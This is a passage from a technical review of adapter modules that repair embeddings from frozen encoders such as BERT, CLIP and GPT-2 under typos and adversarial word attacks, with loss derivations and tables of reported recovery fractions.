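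Chen and colleagues solve the problem before the encoder's first layer. BERT's tokeniser splits "misspelling" into "miss", "pel" and "ling". When two letters are swapped, it produces "mi", "sp", "sell" and "ing", none of which match the original pieces. Their module treats any split word as unfamiliar and replaces all its pieces with a single vector, so each spelling takes up one position in the input.

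The researchers compared replacing a word's pieces with the new vector and adding the vector to each piece. On SST-2 film reviews with one typo per sentence, BERT alone was right 77.2% of the time. Adding the vector left accuracy at 77.2%, and replacing the pieces raised it to 81.4%. Clean accuracy was 91.5% with and without the replacement, so the recovery fraction is 0.29. The typos were random. The researchers also averaged over five learning rates, which suggests that they trained BERT on the task, so this probably isn't a test of a fully frozen encoder. The method also replaces correctly spelled rare words. In a test of finding names in clean text, the score fell from 91.2 to 89.9.

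### The training losses

With f again for the frozen encoder and g for the adapter, the basic loss is the squared distance between the repaired embedding of an attacked prompt S' and the embedding of its clean original S:

‖g(f(S')) − f(S)‖²

An adapter trained on this alone has no reason to leave clean prompts unchanged, so defenders usually add an identity term:

‖g(f(S)) − f(S)‖²

A contrastive term goes further and asks that the repaired embedding be closer to its own clean prompt than to other prompts. For a batch of clean prompts S_1, S_2 and so on, the loss for the copy of prompt i is

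−log [ exp(sim(g(f(S'_i)), f(S_i)) / τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(g(f(S'_i)), f(S_j)) / τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and the temperature τ controls how much the nearest rivals count. Chen and colleagues use τ = 0.07, as do Heydari and colleagues. At that value, a rival whose cosine similarity is 0.1 lower than another's counts about a quarter as much.

The contrastive term matters most when the module must avoid confusing similarly spelled words. Chen and colleagues add hard negatives, which are words with similar spellings but different meanings, such as "dispelling" for "misspelling". In a version of the system built on simple word vectors, removing them lowered accuracy on clean SST-2 reviews from 81.4% to 78.6%. Replacing the contrastive loss with squared error lowered it to 76.0%. For prompts, useful hard negatives would be pairs like "bear" and "beer".

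A contrastive loss is a poor replacement for squared distance when another system has to use the module's output, because it depends only on the directions of the embeddings. If both the clean and the attacked prompts pass through the trained module, as in CDAE, the module can also rotate the whole space without changing the loss. Its output would then no longer match stored document vectors.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (*Robust CLIP*, 2024) show how much the choice of training target can matter. They retrained CLIP's image encoder to resist altered pictures by keeping its embeddings close to the original ones. An older method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify ImageNet pictures by cosine similarity. The researchers plugged both encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, without retraining the rest of it. LLaVA's average score on clean pictures was 76.2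 with the original encoder, 71.1 with theirs and 61.6 with TeCoA's. They think TeCoA did worse because it fits one fixed list of classes and because cosine similarity lets the lengths of embeddings change arbitrarily, although LLaVA uses those lengths.

All these losses average over the attacked copies in the training data, but an attacker picks the worst copy. A worst-case objective like LEAF's therefore counts only the largest squared distance over the permitted copies of each prompt. If only one edit in 10,000 does great damage, its distance has a weight of 1/10,000 in the average but alone determines the maximum. The clean prompt is also a permitted S', with no characters changed, so a small worst-case loss guarantees a small error on clean prompts too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify training on the worst edit found at each step. The theorem assumes that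 the search finds the true maximum, so the method is approximate in practice.

### Squared error leads to an average

Suppose an adapter receives the attacked embedding z, and several clean prompts could have led to it. Let Z be the unknown clean embedding and m = E[Z | z] its average over those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. If the adapter returns c, its expected squared error is

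E[‖c − Z‖² | z] = ‖c − m‖² + E[‖Z − m‖² | z]

The cross term vanishes because Z − m averages to zero. The second term doesn't depend on c, so the expected squared error is smallest when c = m. Given enough data, a flexible enough adapter trained with squared error therefore outputs the conditional mean of the clean embedding.

Training with squared error can push the module toward an embedding that doesn't belong to any real prompt. For example, "a photo of a lxon" might come from "lion" or from "loon", a water bird. If 80% of such prompts in the training data came from "lion" and the rest from "loon", the output that minimizes squared error is 0.8 times the lion embedding plus 0.2 times the loon embedding.

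The arithmetic is simplest for a linear adapter that treats each direction separately. Let x be the clean coordinate in one direction, with mean zero and variance s², and let the attack add independent noise with mean zero and variance n². The adapter multiplies the attacked coordinate by a number a. Its expected squared error is a²(s² + n²) − 2as² + s², which is smallest at

a = s² / (s² + n²)

If the noise variance is 1 and the signal variance is 4, then a = 0.8, and the adapter changes the coordinate only a little. If the signal variance is instead 0.25, then a = 0.2, and the adapter removes most of the coordinate because most of its variance is noise. This also removes most of the signal, which harms clean prompts.

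Adding an identity term with equal weight changes the best multiplier to s² / (s² + n²/2), as if the noise variance were half as large. The table gives the mean squared errors with and without the term. Without a defense, an attacked prompt has an error of 1 in each direction and a clean prompt has no error.

| Signal variance | Identity term | Multiplier | Error, attacked | Error, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
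| 4 | no | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 4 | yes | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | no | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Over both directions, the identity term halves the error on clean prompts, from 0.32 to 0.16, and raises the error on attacked prompts only from 1.00 to 1.06. The benefit outweighs the harm in this example, but real attacks are less simple. Their displacement depends on the prompt, because the attacker searches for the edit that harms that prompt most. The displacement also may not average to zero, although an adapter can subtract a constant shift with its bias.

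### A repair that harms another prompt

Now take embeddings with only two numbers. A clean prompt lies at (1, 0), and an attack moves it to (0.8, 0.6), which lowers its cosine similarity to the original from 1 to 0.80. An adapter has learned that attacks mostly disturb the second coordinate, so it removes 90% of it and returns (0.8, 0.06). The cosine similarity is now

0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.997

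The repair is almost perfect by this measure. But the vector's length is now about 0.80 instead of 1, and its distance from the clean embedding is 0.209, down from 0.632. A system that uses embedding length would still receive a noticeably different input.

Suppose also that a different clean prompt has its correct embedding at (0.8, 0.6). The adapter moves this prompt to (0.8, 0.06) too, so its similarity to its correct embedding falls from 1 to about 0.84. A search engine would then return results for the prompt at (1, 0).

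If two meanings reach the same embedding, no module that receives only that embedding can separate them. This is true even of a nonlinear adapter that acts only near (0.8, 0.6) and leaves most of the space alone. The adapter returns the same point for both meanings, and that point's distances to the two correct embeddings must add up to at least the distance between them, which is 0.632 in this example. At least one of the errors is therefore 0.316 or more. If both cases are equally common, the midpoint, (0.9, 0.3), minimises the average squared error but is wrong for both.

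Different prompts can have exactly the same embedding. CLIP lower-cases its input, so "a photo of Turkey" and "a photo of turkey" collide, and no later module can distinguish the country from the bird. Long prompts can also collide because CLIP keeps only 77 tokens. If typos split enough words into extra tokens, CLIP cuts off the last words of a long prompt, and those words have no effect on the output.

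Near-collisions are a more general problem. If two inputs are δ apart and their outputs should be D apart, the adapter must stretch the distance between them by a factor of D/δ. When this factor is large, the adapter also magnifies other small differences, and an attacker can search for edits that exploit this.

Moving the adapter closer to the input can help. Two prompts with the same pooled embedding may have different token sequences, and two misspellings with similar representations after 12 layers may still be distinct in the first layer. But when an attack turns "bear" into "beer", the altered prompt can be identical to one from a user who meant "beer". Only the rest of the prompt can then show which word the user meant, and it often doesn't contain enough information.

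### How much error a classifier tolerates

A classifier doesn't need the exact clean embedding, only one on the right side of its decision boundaries. A linear classifier gives class k the score w_k · z + b_k. Suppose the clean embedding puts it in class y, which leads class k by a margin of m_k, and let e be the error that remains after repair. The lead becomes

m_k + (w_y − w_k) · e

The error can reduce the lead by at most ‖w_y − w_k‖ × ‖e‖, so the decision is safe if, for every other class k,

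‖e‖ < m_k / ‖w_y − w_k‖

The right-hand side is the distance from the clean embedding to the boundary with class k. In the two-dimensional example, suppose class A has weights (1, 0) and class B has weights (0.6, 0.8), with no constants. The clean prompt at (1, 0) scores 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so the margin is 0.4 and the boundary is 0.447 away. The attack produces an error of 0.632, which changes the scores to 0.80 for A and 0.96 for B and flips the decision to B. The repair reduces the error to 0.209, and the decision returns to A, with scores of 0.80 for A and 0.528 for B. However, the adapter also moves the other clean prompt, at (0.8, 0.6), from its correct class B into A.

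This condition is sufficient but often much stricter than necessary, because only the part of the error that points towards a boundary matters. In 768 dimensions, a random error's component along any one direction is typically about 1/28 of the error's length. Random noise can therefore be many times larger than the bound without changing the decision, but an attacker looks for edits whose error points towards the boundary.

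For systems that compare embeddings by cosine similarity, Schlarmann and colleagues prove a similar bound. An error e changes the cosine similarity with any fixed vector by at most 2‖e‖/‖z‖, where z is the original embedding. They state it for image embeddings compared with fixed text embeddings, but the same algebra applies to text embeddings compared with fixed image embeddings. In the worst case, the right class's similarity falls by that much and a rival's rises by as much, so the decision is safe if 4‖e‖/‖z‖ is smaller than the right class's original lead. If that lead is 0.02, the guarantee holds only when the remaining error is below 0.5% of the embedding's length. A trained adapter is unlikely to meet this condition on every prompt, so defenders still have to measure accuracy directly.

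### Closer, but in the wrong region

Image generators and language models use embeddings in more complicated ways than a linear classifier does, and their results can even be worse when the distance is smaller. The best evidence comes from models that answer questions about pictures. *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, ICML 2026) studied such models, in which an image encoder passes a sequence of vectors to a language model. The researchers degraded pictures with noise, blur, compression and low resolution. Stronger degradation moved the encoder's output further from its output for the clean picture and led to worse answers.

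Full fine-tuning, LoRA and two kinds of adapter were each trained on 75,000 pairs of clean and degraded pictures, with squared distance as the only loss. All four reduced the distance but made the model's answers worse. Full fine-tuning and LoRA could also damage the encoder severely.

The researchers' explanation is that the language model has learned to work with a particular distribution of image vectors, and that training on squared distance doesn't keep the corrected vectors within it. As evidence, they report that after training on squared distance alone, each corrected vector was closer to its own clean version, but the corrected vectors as a group were less like the clean ones by several measures.

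This might happen because the conditional mean minimizes squared error. When a blurred picture could have come from several clean ones, that mean is the average of their vectors, which can lie where no clean picture's vectors do. The blend of "lion" and "loon" is the same problem in text.

To prevent this, the researchers added a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish clean vectors from corrected ones. They trained the adapters to match the clean vectors and to produce corrected vectors that the discriminator classifies as clean. The discriminator is needed only during training. The adapters sit in every block of the frozen image encoder. Each adds a correction that starts at zero and has three branches: attention within small windows of the picture, a small network applied to each vector, and a step that takes the largest values in a neighbourhood.

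On R-Bench, a test with degraded pictures, the score rose only slightly, from 58.79 to 59.39. A version with only the small-network branch, also trained with the discriminator, reached 59.19, so the other two branches added little. That version scored 60.12 on the undegraded reference pictures. If the original model scores about the same there, degradation lowers its score by only about 1.3 points, and the full adapter recovers nearly half of that. The adapters took 17 milliseconds per picture, while restoring the picture first brought the total time to nearly a second, about five times what the model takes alone.

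The corruptions were ordinary image faults, and nobody searched for the most damaging ones, so the result doesn't show that a discriminator would help against attacked prompts. A discriminator also can't check meaning. If the attacked prompt was about a lion, it would accept the embedding of "a photo of a loon" as genuine, so the squared distance to the clean embedding is still necessary. But it can push the adapter to output an embedding of one animal instead of a blend of the two, which gives the next system an input it can use, though some of these embeddings will be of the wrong animal.

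*Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (2026) reports that when labelled data are scarce, trained prompt vectors in the input can also make CLIP's features drift away from the region they occupied after its original training.

A related idea has worked on attacked text, though unevenly. In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, Yang and Liu (2022) trained a prefix that made a frozen GPT-2, a 24-layer language model, output class labels. For training texts that the model classified correctly, they recorded its internal vectors at the position where it predicts the label and found the main directions in which those vectors vary. For each batch of new texts, they then tuned an extra prefix to shrink the part of the bottom three layers' vectors that lies outside these directions. This method needs no clean copy of the text, but the system has to run an optimisation while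 users wait.

The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary prefix, with and without the extra one.

| Attack | SST-2, without | SST-2, with | AG-News, without | AG-News, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 86.5% |
| Synonyms | 16.6% | 50.4% | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Look-alike characters | 1.9% | 44.7% | 24.6% | 24.9% |
| Paraphrases | 31.6% | 58.5% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| Same words put before every text | 5.1% | 85.7% | 52.2% | 76.5% |

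The recovery fraction for look-alike characters is 0.47 on the film reviews and less than 0.01 on the news stories. The method can only correct movement outside the usual directions, and Chowers and colleagues found that rewording a CLIP caption moves its embedding almost entirely within them. The method did best against words placed in front of every text, perhaps because one extra prefix per batch can cancel a disturbance shared by the whole batch.

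## How much do such modules recover in text classification and similarity tasks?

Few experiments on text classification or sentence similarity test a repair adapter directly, which would require a frozen encoder, training pairs of clean and attacked prompts, and a count of the correct answers the adapter restores. CDAE, the module that Heydari and colleagues put after a frozen BERT, comes closest, but they trained it on random edits and did not test it on a downstream task. Other modules recover a good deal of accuracy under real attacks, but their developers had usually retrained the encoder first or trained the module on the task itself.

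### A denoising autoencoder on frozen BERT

CDAE is short for contrastive denoising autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses a vector into a shorter code and then expands the code again. CDAE's input is the average of BERT's final token vectors, which has 768 numbers. Layers of 512 and 256 units compress it to a code of 128 numbers, and a mirror-image network expands the code back to 768. The weight matrices in the two halves hold

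2 × (768 × 512 + 512 × 256 + 256 × 128) ≈ 1.1 million

weights, about 1% of BERT's, and a laptop graphics card was enough to train them. Unlike a bottleneck adapter, CDAE has no path that carries the original embedding around the bottleneck. It therefore can't start out as the identity function, and it loses any detail of a clean embedding that doesn't fit into the code.

Heydari and colleagues took sentences from SNLI, a dataset for research on whether one sentence follows from another, and ignored its labels. Most of the sentences are short, averaging about nine words. The researchers made a perturbed copy of each one by replacing content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with random synonyms, deleting them, or overwriting them with the token BERT uses for a hidden word. During training, they changed 70% of the content words in every copy.

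The loss gives equal weight to a contrastive loss on the 128-number codes, with batches of 512 sentences, and the squared error between the expanded vector and the clean BERT embedding. The squared error is computed for both the perturbed copy and the clean sentence, so it includes an identity term.

The researchers perturbed 3,000 new sentences and measured how similar each one was to its original. They then used each perturbed sentence as a query to find its original among the 3,000 clean sentences. With 10% of the content words changed, CDAE found the original more than 99% of the time. With 50% changed, it found the original 98.3% of the time when words were replaced with synonyms, 96.8% when they were hidden and 87.7% when they were deleted.

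The table shows results with 90% of the content words changed. Sentence-BERT and SimCSE are encoders trained to give similar sentences similar embeddings.

| Model | Similarity, synonyms | Similarity, hidden | Similarity, deleted | Found, synonyms | Found, hidden | Found, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 46% | at most 16% | at most 13% |
| Sentence-BERT | not given | 0.39 | 0.26 | 67% | at most 16% | at most 13% |
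| SimCSE | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 84% | 16% | 13% |
| CDAE | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 91% | 66% | 47% |

CDAE's lead is large, but it appears mainly where the edits have destroyed much of the sentence. With up to about 30% of the content words replaced by synonyms, all four models found the original almost every time, so by this measure there was almost nothing to repair. Deleting all the content words from "a man in a red shirt plays guitar on the street" leaves only "a in a on the". CDAE may be recognising originals partly by their pattern of small words, which helps in this test but might not help a classifier. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that strong edits may change the meaning and that their test measures stability.

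The similarity scores are also hard to compare across models because each model has its own embedding space. A module that returned the same vector for every sentence would score a perfect 1. Such a module would fail the search test, which is why Heydari and colleagues added it. But of the four models, only CDAE had been trained to match sentences with copies edited in the same three ways.

All these scores are for the 128-number code, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to repair a deployed encoder. Neither a classifier trained on BERT's embeddings nor a search index full of them works with that code. The expanded 768-number vector could replace the original embedding, since the squared-error loss trains it to match, but Heydari and colleagues report no score for it. A suitable test would feed that vector to a classifier trained on clean BERT embeddings and measure the classifier's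 accuracy. They leave performance on such tasks as an open question, so CDAE has no recovery fraction. They also excluded adversarial attacks from the start, and nobody searched for the edits that would harm CDAE most.

### Removing noise from hidden states

Li and colleagues put their method, DiffuseDef, through much harder tests, but it doesn't start from an ordinary encoder. They first fine-tune BERT and a classifier together, using an adversarial training method such as FreeLB++, which adds harmful perturbations to the word vectors. They then freeze both and train one attention layer between them.

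The layer learns to remove random noise, much as an image generator does. If h is the encoder's output for a clean text, a noisy version at step t is

h_t = √ā_t h + √(1 − ā_t) ε

where ε is random noise and ā_t shrinks as t grows, so later steps contain more noise. The layer receives h_t and t, predicts ε, and learns from the squared error of its prediction. It never sees an attacked prompt during training.

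When a text arrives, the encoder processes it once. DiffuseDef makes ten copies of the output and adds one step of noise to each, with a standard deviation of only about 0.01. It then removes noise five times. If β_t is the share of noise that belongs to step t and ε̂ is the layer's prediction, each removal computes

(h_t − β_t ε̂ / √(1 − ā_t)) / √(1 − β_t)

and the sampling formula adds a little fresh noise. Finally, the classifier reads the average of the ten results. Removing five steps of noise after adding one makes sense only if the attack has displaced the vectors in roughly the way noise would, and the method assumes that it has.

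Li and colleagues tested DiffuseDef on AG-News stories, IMDB film reviews and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset with TextFooler, with BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacement words, and with TextBugger, which can also change characters. The attacks could change up to 30% of the words in a news story, 10% in a film review and 20% in a QNLI text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

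| Dataset | Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | Ordinary | 94.4 | 10.2 | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| AG-News | FreeLB++ | 95.0 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 44.6 |
| AG-News | FreeLB++ and DiffuseDef | 94.8 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 84.6 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 93.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 94.3 | 44.2 | 39.6 | 40.6 |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ and DiffuseDef | 94.4 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
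| QNLI | Ordinary | 90.8 | 21.5 | 15.5 | 13.3 |
| QNLI | FreeLB++ | 90.3 | 45.6 | 40.2 | 30.5 |
| QNLI | FreeLB++ and DiffuseDef | 90.3 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 64.4 |

Relative to the FreeLB++ encoder, the added layer has a recovery fraction under TextFooler of 0.74 on AG-News, 0.76 on IMDB and 0.47 on QNLI, and it lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On AG-News, accuracy under attack rises by 74.3 points, from 10.2% to 84.5%, with 44.5 points coming from retraining the encoder and 29.8 from the layer.

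An ablation on AG-News is more informative about ordinary encoders. Without adversarial training, DiffuseDef reached 80.3% accuracy under TextFooler, 80.9% under TextBugger and 80.5% under BERT-Attack. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery fractions are 0.83, 0.80 and 0.79, which are higher than 0.74 only because the undefended model starts so low. This is the best result here for a module on an encoder that had not been adversarially trained, although the encoder had been fine-tuned on news stories. The paper gives no clean accuracy for this version.

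It is less clear that DiffuseDef works by moving embeddings back, because it reduced the average distance between the hidden states of clean and attacked texts only from 12.5 to 10.7. In other ablations on AG-News, the FreeLB++ encoder alone scored 54.7% under TextFooler. Averaging noisy copies without denoising them gave 57.1%, denoising a single copy gave 64.2%, and denoising several copies and averaging them gave 84.5%.

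Part of the gain probably comes from making the attacker's search harder. TextFooler removes each word in turn and measures the change in the classifier's confidence to decide which words to replace, and random noise makes those measurements less reliable. With a single noisy copy, though, the classifier's answer varies between queries, so an attacker who makes hundreds of queries will sometimes get a wrong answer by chance. Averaging ten copies makes this rarer, which would explain why the two parts work so much better together. Attacks on DiffuseDef needed 877 queries on average, compared with 426 for FreeLB++ alone.

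In one example, denoising does seem to repair the text. An attack changed "Manchester United" to "Manchester Nations", and the FreeLB++ classifier labelled the sports story as world news. With three or more denoising steps, it labelled the story as sport again. Li and colleagues used BERT's word predictor to turn the denoised vectors back into text, and after five steps "nations" had become "united". But "embarrassing" had disappeared from both the clean and the attacked versions. The layer seems to keep words that indicate the topic and blur many others. That is fine for sorting news, but it may be why the method recovers less on QNLI, where the answer can depend on a detail. An image generator would also need the details.

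DiffuseDef raises the computation for a 256-token text from 46 to 267 billion operations. It also gives weaker protection against attackers who can see the model's weights. Under two such attacks, its accuracy was 59.4% on AG-News (T-PGD) and 28.2% on IMDB (SemAttack), compared with 19.6% and 3.4% for FreeLB++ alone. Neither attack was designed to get around the layer's randomness.

*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) takes a related approach. According to *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023), it trains a generative model on the vectors of normal text, then projects each input onto the region the model covers before classifying it. The projection delays every request. DiffuseDef's comparisons don't include this method, so it is hard to say which is better.

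### Adapters and prefixes that learn the task

Adapters between an encoder's layers usually learn a task from its labels, and any robustness is a by-product of that training. They can make a classifier more robust, but they don't produce a repaired embedding that other systems could use.

In an early example, Han and colleagues trained bottleneck adapters in two stages, first to predict hidden words in the task's own texts and then to predict the labels. Clean accuracy on SST-2 was 92.8%, compared with 92.3% for full fine-tuning. Without the first stage, the adapters did worse than full fine-tuning on eight of nine GLUE tasks. The fully fine-tuned models in this comparison didn't get that stage, so the small gain in clean accuracy may come from the extra training. The paper shows its results against PWWS, a synonym attack, only in a chart, which is not enough to calculate a recovery fraction.

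Yang and Liu report full scores for their method, which tunes an extra prefix for a frozen GPT-2 at inference time. Under PWWS attacks, it recovers 44% of the lost performance on SST-2, 25% on AG-News and 20% on SNLI, without reducing performance on clean text. On SNLI, where the model must judge how two sentences relate, it recovers only 3% of the performance lost to paraphrases.

The method did best when the attacker put the same words before every text, possibly because it tunes one prefix for a whole batch. To check this, Yang and Liu processed SST-2 reviews one at a time. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 73.1%, but it was 5.1% without the extra prefix, so most of the gain doesn't depend on sharing a prefix across a batch.

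They also trained an ordinary prefix on SST-2 reviews that PWWS had attacked, which is closer to how a repair adapter is trained. The table shows accuracy without the extra prefix after different numbers of passes through the data.

| Training | Clean | Synonyms (PWWS) | Look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked copies | 92.5% | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| Attacked copies, 20 passes | 87.2% | 48.1% | 42.1% |
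| Attacked copies, 50 passes | 86.8% | 55.1% | 35.0% |
| Attacked copies, 100 passes | 91.2% | 56.6% | 23.0% |

Longer training kept improving protection against synonym substitutions but reduced protection against look-alike characters. A defender who measured only the attack used in training would have chosen 100 passes and missed this loss. Adding the extra prefix to the model trained for 100 passes brought accuracy to 62.6% under PWWS and 47.0% with look-alike characters, but lowered clean accuracy to 90.4%.

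Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, deal with the conflict between clean and attacked texts by training separate adapters for them. The pretrained weights W_0 of BERT or RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, stay frozen. For each input, the system uses the weights

W_0 + β A_clean + (1 − β) A_attacked

where the two A terms are the adapters' weights. The mixing weight β depends on how uncertain the predictions are. If the clean model gives a confident answer, β is close to 1. If its answer is nearly a coin toss, which the researchers take as a sign of an attack, the attacked adapter gets more weight.

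The adapters were tested on five tasks with six attacks. For RoBERTa, under word-level attacks that the adapters had trained on, they raised average accuracy from 49.7% to 71.4%, recovering 52% of the accuracy lost to the attacks. Accuracy on clean text fell only from 91.7% to 91.6%. For BERT, they recovered 48% of the loss and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. Recovery varied widely between tasks. Under TextFooler, RoBERTa recovered 83% of the loss on RTE, a small test of whether one text follows from another, but 28% on QNLI.

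RoBERTa's recovery fraction against word-level attacks that were not in the training data was 0.38 after training on one attack, and rose to 0.46 when Nguyen and Le trained on three. This fits with Yang and Liu's finding that training on one attack also helps against others, but less than it helps against the attack used in training.

Accuracy on attacked texts can be misleading. A BERT model trained only on texts attacked by TextFooler classified 68.6% of attacked SST-2 reviews correctly but only 23.6% of clean ones, where guessing would get about half right. The model may have learned to reverse the original classifier's answers, which works well if many of its training texts fooled that classifier. Mixing in the clean adapter avoids this problem as long as β distinguishes clean texts from attacked ones, but a detector that used a threshold on β missed a quarter of the attacked texts.

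### Extra layers around BERT

One way to handle the fragments of a misspelt word is to add a layer to BERT that translates them before they reach the original layers. Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *BERTwich*, tried this by adding untrained layers below BERT's 12 layers, above them, or in both places. They left BERT unfrozen and trained the whole enlarged model to predict hidden words in Wikipedia text with 5% character noise, which took almost three days on one graphics card. They then fine-tuned it on SST-2 with a clean copy and a noised copy of every review.

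The test replaced one letter in every word with a letter from a neighbouring key. The next table compares ordinary BERT with each kind of training at its best noise level.

| Model | Clean SST-2 | One typo per word |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 91.0% | 51.5% |
| BERT, noised fine-tuning | 91.6% | 66.1% |
| BERT, noisy Wikipedia and noised fine-tuning | 89.1% | 73.8% |
| The same with a new bottom layer | 88.1% | 74.7% |

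The last model has a recovery fraction of 0.59 and scores 2.9 points lower on clean text. Almost all of the gain came from training on noisy text. The new layer added 0.9 points, less than the uncertainty in either score.

In ordinary BERT, the final vectors of a word and its misspelt copy had an average cosine similarity of 0.24. Training on noisy Wikipedia text raised this to 0.54, and two extra layers at the top raised it to 0.77. Yet the model with the extra layers scored at most 73.9% on reviews with typos, about the same as BERT without them, so bringing the vectors much closer together made no visible difference to the task.

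In another version, Srivastava and Chiang kept BERT's original weights frozen and trained LoRA matrices on clean and noised SST-2 reviews. This version reached 65.0% accuracy on the typo test, compared with 66.1% for full fine-tuning on noised reviews and 51.6% for LoRA trained without noise. So small trained matrices captured nearly all of the benefit of noised fine-tuning, at least on random typos. The paper reports no LoRA score on clean text, so the fraction of lost accuracy it recovers is unknown. Srivastava and Chiang suggest training the extra layers on their own in a way that keeps them compatible with the rest of the model, which would be much closer to a repair adapter.

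### A strong encoder can be made worse

Most of these experiments used BERT, which is a weak starting point for sentence similarity. In *When Does Complexity Conditioning Help a Frozen Sentence Embedding?*, Hwang (2026) put a small adapter after a frozen Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. The adapter was meant to adjust embeddings to the difficulty of the sentence, and the experiments included no attacked prompts. But a repair adapter on pooled embeddings would have the same setup, so the results show what such a module can do to a modern encoder.

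The simple version of the adapter estimates how complex a sentence is and multiplies each number in the embedding by a factor close to 1. On STS-B, which is scored by rank correlation with human ratings of similarity, the encoder reached 0.911 without the adapter and 0.0019 less with it. The share of sentences for which the search ranked the right partner first also fell by 0.7 percentage points. These losses are small, but the adapter brought no benefit to offset them. On PAWS, a harder test whose sentence pairs share many words but often differ in meaning, the adapter did no better than one that ignored complexity.

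Hwang traced the failure to the signal, sentence length, which had a correlation of only 0.05 with the encoder's errors and so gave almost no information about which embeddings needed changing. A target built from word overlap and the correct labels had a correlation of 0.98 with the errors on PAWS, but the adapter still couldn't predict it from a single embedding, because the difficulty of a comparison depends on both sentences.

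A version that takes both embeddings as input and adds a small correction to their similarity worked better. Using a separate model's estimate of difficulty, it raised the score by 0.022 on STS-B and by 0.037 on QQP, a question-pair test, but didn't change the scores on PAWS or a fourth test. It outputs a score for a pair of texts, so it can reorder search results but can't supply a repaired embedding.

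Hwang recommends checking whether a signal predicts the frozen encoder's errors before training an adapter on it. A defender could similarly test whether the embedding alone is enough to tell that a prompt was attacked. If it isn't, the adapter has to apply much the same correction to clean and attacked prompts, which can do more harm to a strong encoder than to a weak one.

### The scores side by side

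The recovery fractions in the final table can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests differ too much. The attacks on DiffuseDef searched for weaknesses in the defended system. Nguyen and Le used sets of attacked texts made in advance, so the attacks couldn't be adapted to the defence, and the typos in the BERTwich test were random. "Clean" and "attacked" are scores without the defence, and the figure in brackets is the clean score with it. All scores are accuracies in per cent except the Qwen3 adapter's, which is a rank correlation.

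| Method | What was frozen | Attacked or noised training copies | Attack and test | Clean | Attacked | Defended | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAE | BERT | Random word edits | No task tested | – | – | – | – |
| DiffuseDef | BERT after FreeLB++ | None, only random noise on vectors | TextFooler, AG-News | 95.0 (94.8) | 54.7 | 84.5 | 0.74 |
| DiffuseDef without FreeLB++ | BERT after ordinary fine-tuning | None, only random noise on vectors | TextFooler, AG-News | 94.4 (not given) | 10.2 | 80.3 | 0.83 |
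| Bottleneck adapters, 2021 | BERT | None | PWWS, SST-2 | 92.3 (92.8) | no figure | no figure | – |
| Robust prefix-tuning | GPT-2 | None | PWWS, SST-2 | 92.5 (92.6) | 16.6 | 50.4 | 0.44 |
| Adapters Mixup, known attacks | RoBERTa | Attacked texts with labels | Word-level, five tasks | 91.7 (91.6) | 49.7 | 71.4 | 0.52 |
| Adapters Mixup, one known attack | RoBERTa | Attacked texts with labels | Other word-level attacks, five tasks | 91.7 (91.6) | 49.7 | 65.7 | 0.38 |
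| BERTwich, new bottom layer | Nothing | Random character noise | One typo per word, SST-2 | 91.0 (88.1) | 51.5 | 74.7 | 0.59 |
| LoRA, from the BERTwich paper | BERT's original weights | Random character noise | One typo per word, SST-2 | not given | 51.6 | 65.0 | – |
| Qwen3 adapter, simple version | Qwen3 0.6B | None | No attack, STS-B | 0.911 (0.909) | – | – | – |

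## How much do they recover in image generation and search?

No one appears to have published a recovery figure for an adapter in image generation. To get one, researchers would have to train the adapter on a frozen CLIP, T5 or language-model encoder with clean and attacked prompts, then check whether pictures generated from the attacked prompts match the clean prompts again. Existing modules for generators remove unsafe content instead. In search, the closest module defends against corrupted documents rather than altered queries.

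### Studies that come close

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) noted a lack of defences against prompts with a little random noise, such as five extra characters at the end. Other studies cover parts of the problem. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the right test, scoring pictures generated from attacked captions against the original captions, but they retrain the encoder. *ProTIP* (2024) reports that spell-checkers in front of the encoder can make generators more resistant to character edits.

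Martirosyan and Karmanov (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding–Level Augmentation*, trained the generator to tolerate damaged embeddings. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL to draw particular objects, such as a backpack or a clock, while setting some of the prompt's token vectors to zero or multiplying them by random numbers. To test the models, they had GPT-4o write altered prompts and compared each resulting picture with a training photograph. For Stable Diffusion 3, the version trained on damaged embeddings did better than the ordinary one in 65% of cases, averaged over 11 objects, where 50% would mean no difference. This comparison doesn't measure how much of the prompt's meaning was restored, because a picture can resemble the training photograph of a backpack and still ignore the rest of the prompt.

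### Embedding Sanitizer

Embedding Sanitizer, which Qiu and colleagues attached to Stable Diffusion 1.4, has the most detailed results of the modules applied to a generator's text encoder. Its training target for "a nude person" is "a dressed person", so the user gets a safe substitute that differs by design from what the prompt meant.

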